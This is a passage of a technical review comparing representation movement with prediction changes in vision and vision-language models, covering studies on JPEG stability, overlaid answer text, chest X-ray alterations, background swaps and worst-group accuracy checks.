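They also trained ViT-L/14 further to make it more stable under JPEG compression. One loss term pulled the vectors of compressed copies towards the vector of the original. A second term, with weight λ, kept each picture's vector close to the one the encoder gave before this training.

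| λ | Average radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.31% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 67.99% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.61% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be 0.1% accurate, so the most stable encoder is useless with CLIP's captions. Training a new classification head might recover some accuracy, but with λ at 0, the loss did not penalize the encoder for giving different images the same representation.

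Kvinge and colleagues found a milder mismatch between stability and accuracy in networks that were not deliberately optimised for stability. They trained four network designs to classify ships and other maritime objects in overhead images, starting from either random weights or weights learned on ImageNet. The networks that started from random weights were more invariant to rotation, measured by normalised Euclidean distance, but tended to be slightly less accurate.

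The correlation between relative stability and test error that Petrini and colleagues reported does compare networks, but not their responses to backgrounds.

### Answers that survive a large movement

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, appear to contradict the positive evidence. When they altered the pictures shown to vision-language models answering multiple-choice questions, many answers stayed the same while the internal vectors moved a long way. The alterations included small shifts, crops and rotations, as well as phrases such as "Answer is B" written on the picture, always naming an option that the model had not chosen.

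Movement is the cosine distance in the language model's last layer, averaged over the words of a free-form answer. The table gives it as a percentage of the typical distance between unrelated pictures. A flip is a change in the model's most probable option.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL-2B, movement | Qwen3-VL-2B, flips | Gemma-3-4B, movement | Gemma-3-4B, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 4.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.1% |
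| Sideways shift | 4.1% | 6.2% | 10.5% | 9.7% |
| Padding or cropping | 4.6% | 6.5% | 11.4% | 10.2% |
| Rescaling and padding | 5.7% | 8.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 8.8% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| Written answer | 77.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% | 20.3% |

In Qwen, the written answer moved the vectors almost as far as replacing the picture with an unrelated one, yet about 81% of the answers did not change. This is the main evidence for a gap between movement and behaviour. But ranking the six alterations by how far they moved the vectors gives the same order in Qwen as ranking them by how often they flipped the answer. In Gemma, only rotation and the written answer switch order.

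The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues related average movement to average accuracy, and in Wani and colleagues' results, alterations that moved the vectors farther also usually changed more answers. Many individual answers stayed the same in both studies. Even glass blur, the worst alteration for CLIP on ImageNet, lowered accuracy by only 9.4 points. The margin bound allows for this, because a vector can move far without crossing a boundary if the margin is large or it moves along the boundary.

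They also measured different vectors. Liu and colleagues measured the picture encoder's final output, while Wani and colleagues measured states of the language model, which depend on the question and on the words generated so far. Part of the 77.7% may therefore come from the model phrasing its free answer differently. At the last word of the prompt, before any answer begins, the written phrase produced a cosine distance of 0.134 with an open question and 0.082 when the prompt listed the options, compared with 0.18 for the free answers. The movement's standard deviation was also larger than its mean, so the average describes few individual pictures well.

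A large movement in a representation is not always a fault. Writing "Answer is B" across a picture adds new content, and a model that can read should represent it. Random letters in the same place flipped 6.4% of Qwen's answers and an empty box flipped 4.3%, so most of the phrase's effect on the answers comes from its meaning.

A changed answer isn't always an error. In one run of 27,944 trials, sideways shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, although 4.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong. A movement score may therefore predict how often a model changes its answer and still be a poor predictor of its average accuracy.

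### Movement and diagnosis in chest X-rays

In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) found that how far the representations moved did not track changes in accuracy, even within a single type of alteration. They froze four encoders and trained a small head on each to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They then altered 1,000 test images and recorded the cosine similarity between the new and original vectors and the AUROC of the predictions.

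Brightness and contrast each had four levels. The brightness levels multiplied every pixel by 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 or 2.2, and the contrast levels ran from 0.2 to 2.5. Similarity was often lowest at level 1, where it fell to 0.39 for the encoder CheXWorld and 0.41 for X-WIN, but AUROC kept falling up to level 4. Level 1 cuts brightness to 30% or contrast to 20%, so a large movement there is not surprising, even though Mansur and colleagues call it the mildest setting. However, a smaller movement at the bright end lowered AUROC more. Darkening may move the vectors in directions that hardly affect the head's output. Strong brightening may also turn pale areas pure white and erase detail that darkening mostly preserves.

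Other results fit the simpler expectation that AUROC falls more when representations change more. Under the strongest random noise, I-JEPA's similarity fell to 0.33 and its AUROC dropped from 0.65 to 0.54. I-JEPA was the only one of the four encoders that was trained on everyday photographs. The other three encoders' representations barely changed under noise, and they lost almost no AUROC.

Mansur and colleagues then trained the heads further on clean and altered X-rays together, without changing the encoders. The altered columns show the average AUROC over five kinds of alteration at full strength, including two deliberate attacks.

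| Encoder | Clean, first head | Altered, first head | Altered, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Much of the loss therefore came from the heads, so no distance computed from the encoder's output could have predicted the improvement.

Some of the improvement on altered pictures may simply reflect better heads, because the first heads were poor. A plain linear classifier on I-JEPA's clean vectors reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the first head. With AUROC this low and only 1,000 pictures, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could also be due to chance.

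### Small effects that hide a loss of margin

A background swap can remove much of a classifier's margin while barely changing its output probabilities. Suppose a two-class model has a margin of 8 on one background and 5 on another. The probability of the correct class, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for margin m, falls only from 99.97% to 99.33%. If another change, such as haze, then lowers both margins by 6, the prediction stays correct on the first background, where the margin is 2, but becomes wrong on the second, where it is −1.

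*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) examined pairs of ImageNet-9 images that show the same object on a background from its own class and on one from a random class. It selected pairs in which the probability of the correct class differed by less than 0.02, then applied other corruptions to the background, including blur, noise, colour shifts and shuffled patches. A pair counted as sensitive if any of these corruptions changed the predicted class or moved the correct class's probability by at least 0.20. Some of the selected pairs were sensitive.

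To find such pairs in advance, Lei You starts from a blurred mixture of the two pictures, turns it into each of them in nine stages, and compares the model's outputs for the two partly revealed pictures at each stage. A pair gets a high fragility score if the outputs differ along the way but agree at the end. This score identified the sensitive pairs with an AUROC of 0.878. The average size of the response over all stages had an AUROC of only 0.433, and the size of the final effect had one of 0.316.

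That comparison probably makes the fragility score look better than it is. For pairs with a final effect below 0.02, the score equals the average response size by definition, so the two measures should have the same AUROC among those pairs alone. The difference in AUROC suggests that the ranking also included pairs with larger final effects, which automatically get a fragility score of zero and by definition can't count as sensitive.

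A second experiment, on tabular data rather than pictures, gives better support. Lei You trained 135 classifiers on data with an added artificial yes-or-no factor and an artificial context. In some tasks, the factor hardly mattered in one context but could matter in the other. Among cases with no effect in the first context, the classifiers' fragility scores had a rank correlation of 0.974 with how often predictions changed in the second. The correlation was 0.588 for the total response and 0.148 for the final effect. A negligible effect in one test therefore need not carry over to another. However, all of these measures use the model's output, so the results don't show that distances between embeddings would miss the same cases.

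### Choosing easy or difficult backgrounds

A test can also miss errors because of which backgrounds it uses. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 image models on 953,862 composites in which the object's relation to the scene varied by degrees. They removed the original object from each of 260 scenes and pasted in objects from 918 ImageNet classes.

To measure how far an object is from a scene, they used the last layer of ImageNet classifiers, which holds one weight vector for each class. For every pair of classes, they computed the cosine distance between the two vectors in each of ten classifiers and averaged the results. For each scene, they ranked all classes by their distance from the class of the removed object. If that object was a hen, for example, other birds are closer to the scene than a television is.

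Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models. From the nearest 25 ranks to the farthest 25, it dropped by about 9 to 19 points, with an average of 14.5. The average drop was still 9.9 points after Bersch and colleagues accounted for how hard each cut-out is to recognise, how hard it is to see objects in each scene, and the object's size and position. In a separate sample, accounting for visible edges around the pasted objects barely changed how steeply accuracy fell with distance.

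A study that pastes hens only into scenes meant for other birds could report a small effect for a model that does much worse in more distant scenes. Averaging over near and far scenes would also hide the difference. Reporting accuracy separately for each range of distances avoids both problems.

But which scenes count as far depends on the distance measure. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline with distances based on several kinds of image classifier, and different curves with distances from CLIP's text encoder or from WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. *ContextShift* tested object detectors and scored each pairing of object and background by how often the two occur together. The most common pairings were not the easiest for the detectors. Someone who chooses backgrounds because they look strange may therefore miss the ones that cause the most errors.

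In a minority of scenes, mostly those with streets, rooms and other signs of people, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. A sensitivity score is based on the distance between vectors, which has no sign, so a helpful movement counts the same as a harmful one.

A sensitivity score can also miss errors because of the vector it is computed from. In the transformer ViT-B/16, Bersch and colleagues found errors in which many patches still pointed to the correct object. The summary vector, which feeds the head, had moved towards the object through most of the network but turned away at the last layer. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was still among the summary vector's top five. A score computed from the patches could therefore look reassuring even though the summary vector had crossed the decision boundary.

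### Testing a head on swapped backgrounds

The relation between movement and errors depends on the head, the pictures and the backgrounds, so a sensitivity score needs a direct check. Researchers can train a head on the frozen vectors of the original pictures, test it unchanged on pictures with swapped backgrounds, and report the worst-group accuracy beside the sensitivity score.

The head's training data should contain the same correlation between object and background as the data that later users will have. Fitting the head to balanced data, as in last-layer retraining, measures how well a head could do with this encoder if it had better data. That is also useful to know, but it can't replace the result from a head trained on data with the users' correlation.

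In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) carried out most of this check. They trained three image encoders of the same design on the same captioned images. One used CLIP's objective and another used SigLIP's, both of which push the vectors of mismatched images and captions apart. The third, LeVLJEPA, learns only to predict a caption's vector from its image and an image's vector from its caption. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen vectors of original ImageNet-9 images, then tested it without retraining on Mixed-Same, where the new background suits the object's class, and on Mixed-Rand, where the new background comes from a random class.

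| Encoder's training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP objective | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP objective | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 18.09 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 17.21 | 11.26 |

The three models' accuracies on the original pictures are within one point of each other, and a user could not tell from them that accuracy falls by 17 to 19 points on random backgrounds. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is less sensitive to the background, because its accuracy falls least from the original pictures to either edited version.

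The models rank differently on the background gap, in the last column, which leaves out most of the effect of cutting and pasting. LeVLJEPA does slightly worse than SigLIP, with a gap of 11.26 points against 11.06. Its smaller overall loss therefore comes from handling edited pictures better, or from depending less on the object's exact original scene, and not from a weaker response to the background's class. The difference between the gaps is only about eight of the test set's 4,050 objects, so it could easily be chance. LeVLJEPA is still the most accurate of the three on random backgrounds, which may matter more to a user than the gap.

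The table contains averages, but the check also requires worst-group accuracy, which is hard to estimate on ImageNet-9 because the groups are small. Nine object classes and nine background classes make 81 combinations, with about 50 pictures each if they are equally common. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% in every combination, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of almost 6 points. The lowest of the 81 would typically be about 66%, wrongly suggesting that the classifier does worse on that group. One remedy is to find the worst combination using half of the objects and measure its accuracy on the other half. Another is to use fewer, larger groups, like the four in Waterbirds.

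The head's weights can also help explain why the score and the accuracy disagree. For each picture, (w₁ − w₂) · δ is the exact change in the margin, and comparing it with ‖w₁ − w₂‖ ‖δ‖ shows how much of the movement affects the decision. If an encoder's representations move a lot but its worst-group accuracy is high, most of the movement is probably parallel to the decision boundary, and it could still cause errors with a head trained on other data. If the representations hardly move and accuracy is low on every background, the head may be weak or the vectors may not separate the objects.

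Some of the test pictures should be real photographs of objects in unusual places. Zaazou and Thomas trained an encoder to map each class to an arbitrary vector. It failed on real photographs of animals, but it would have passed a check that used only composites.
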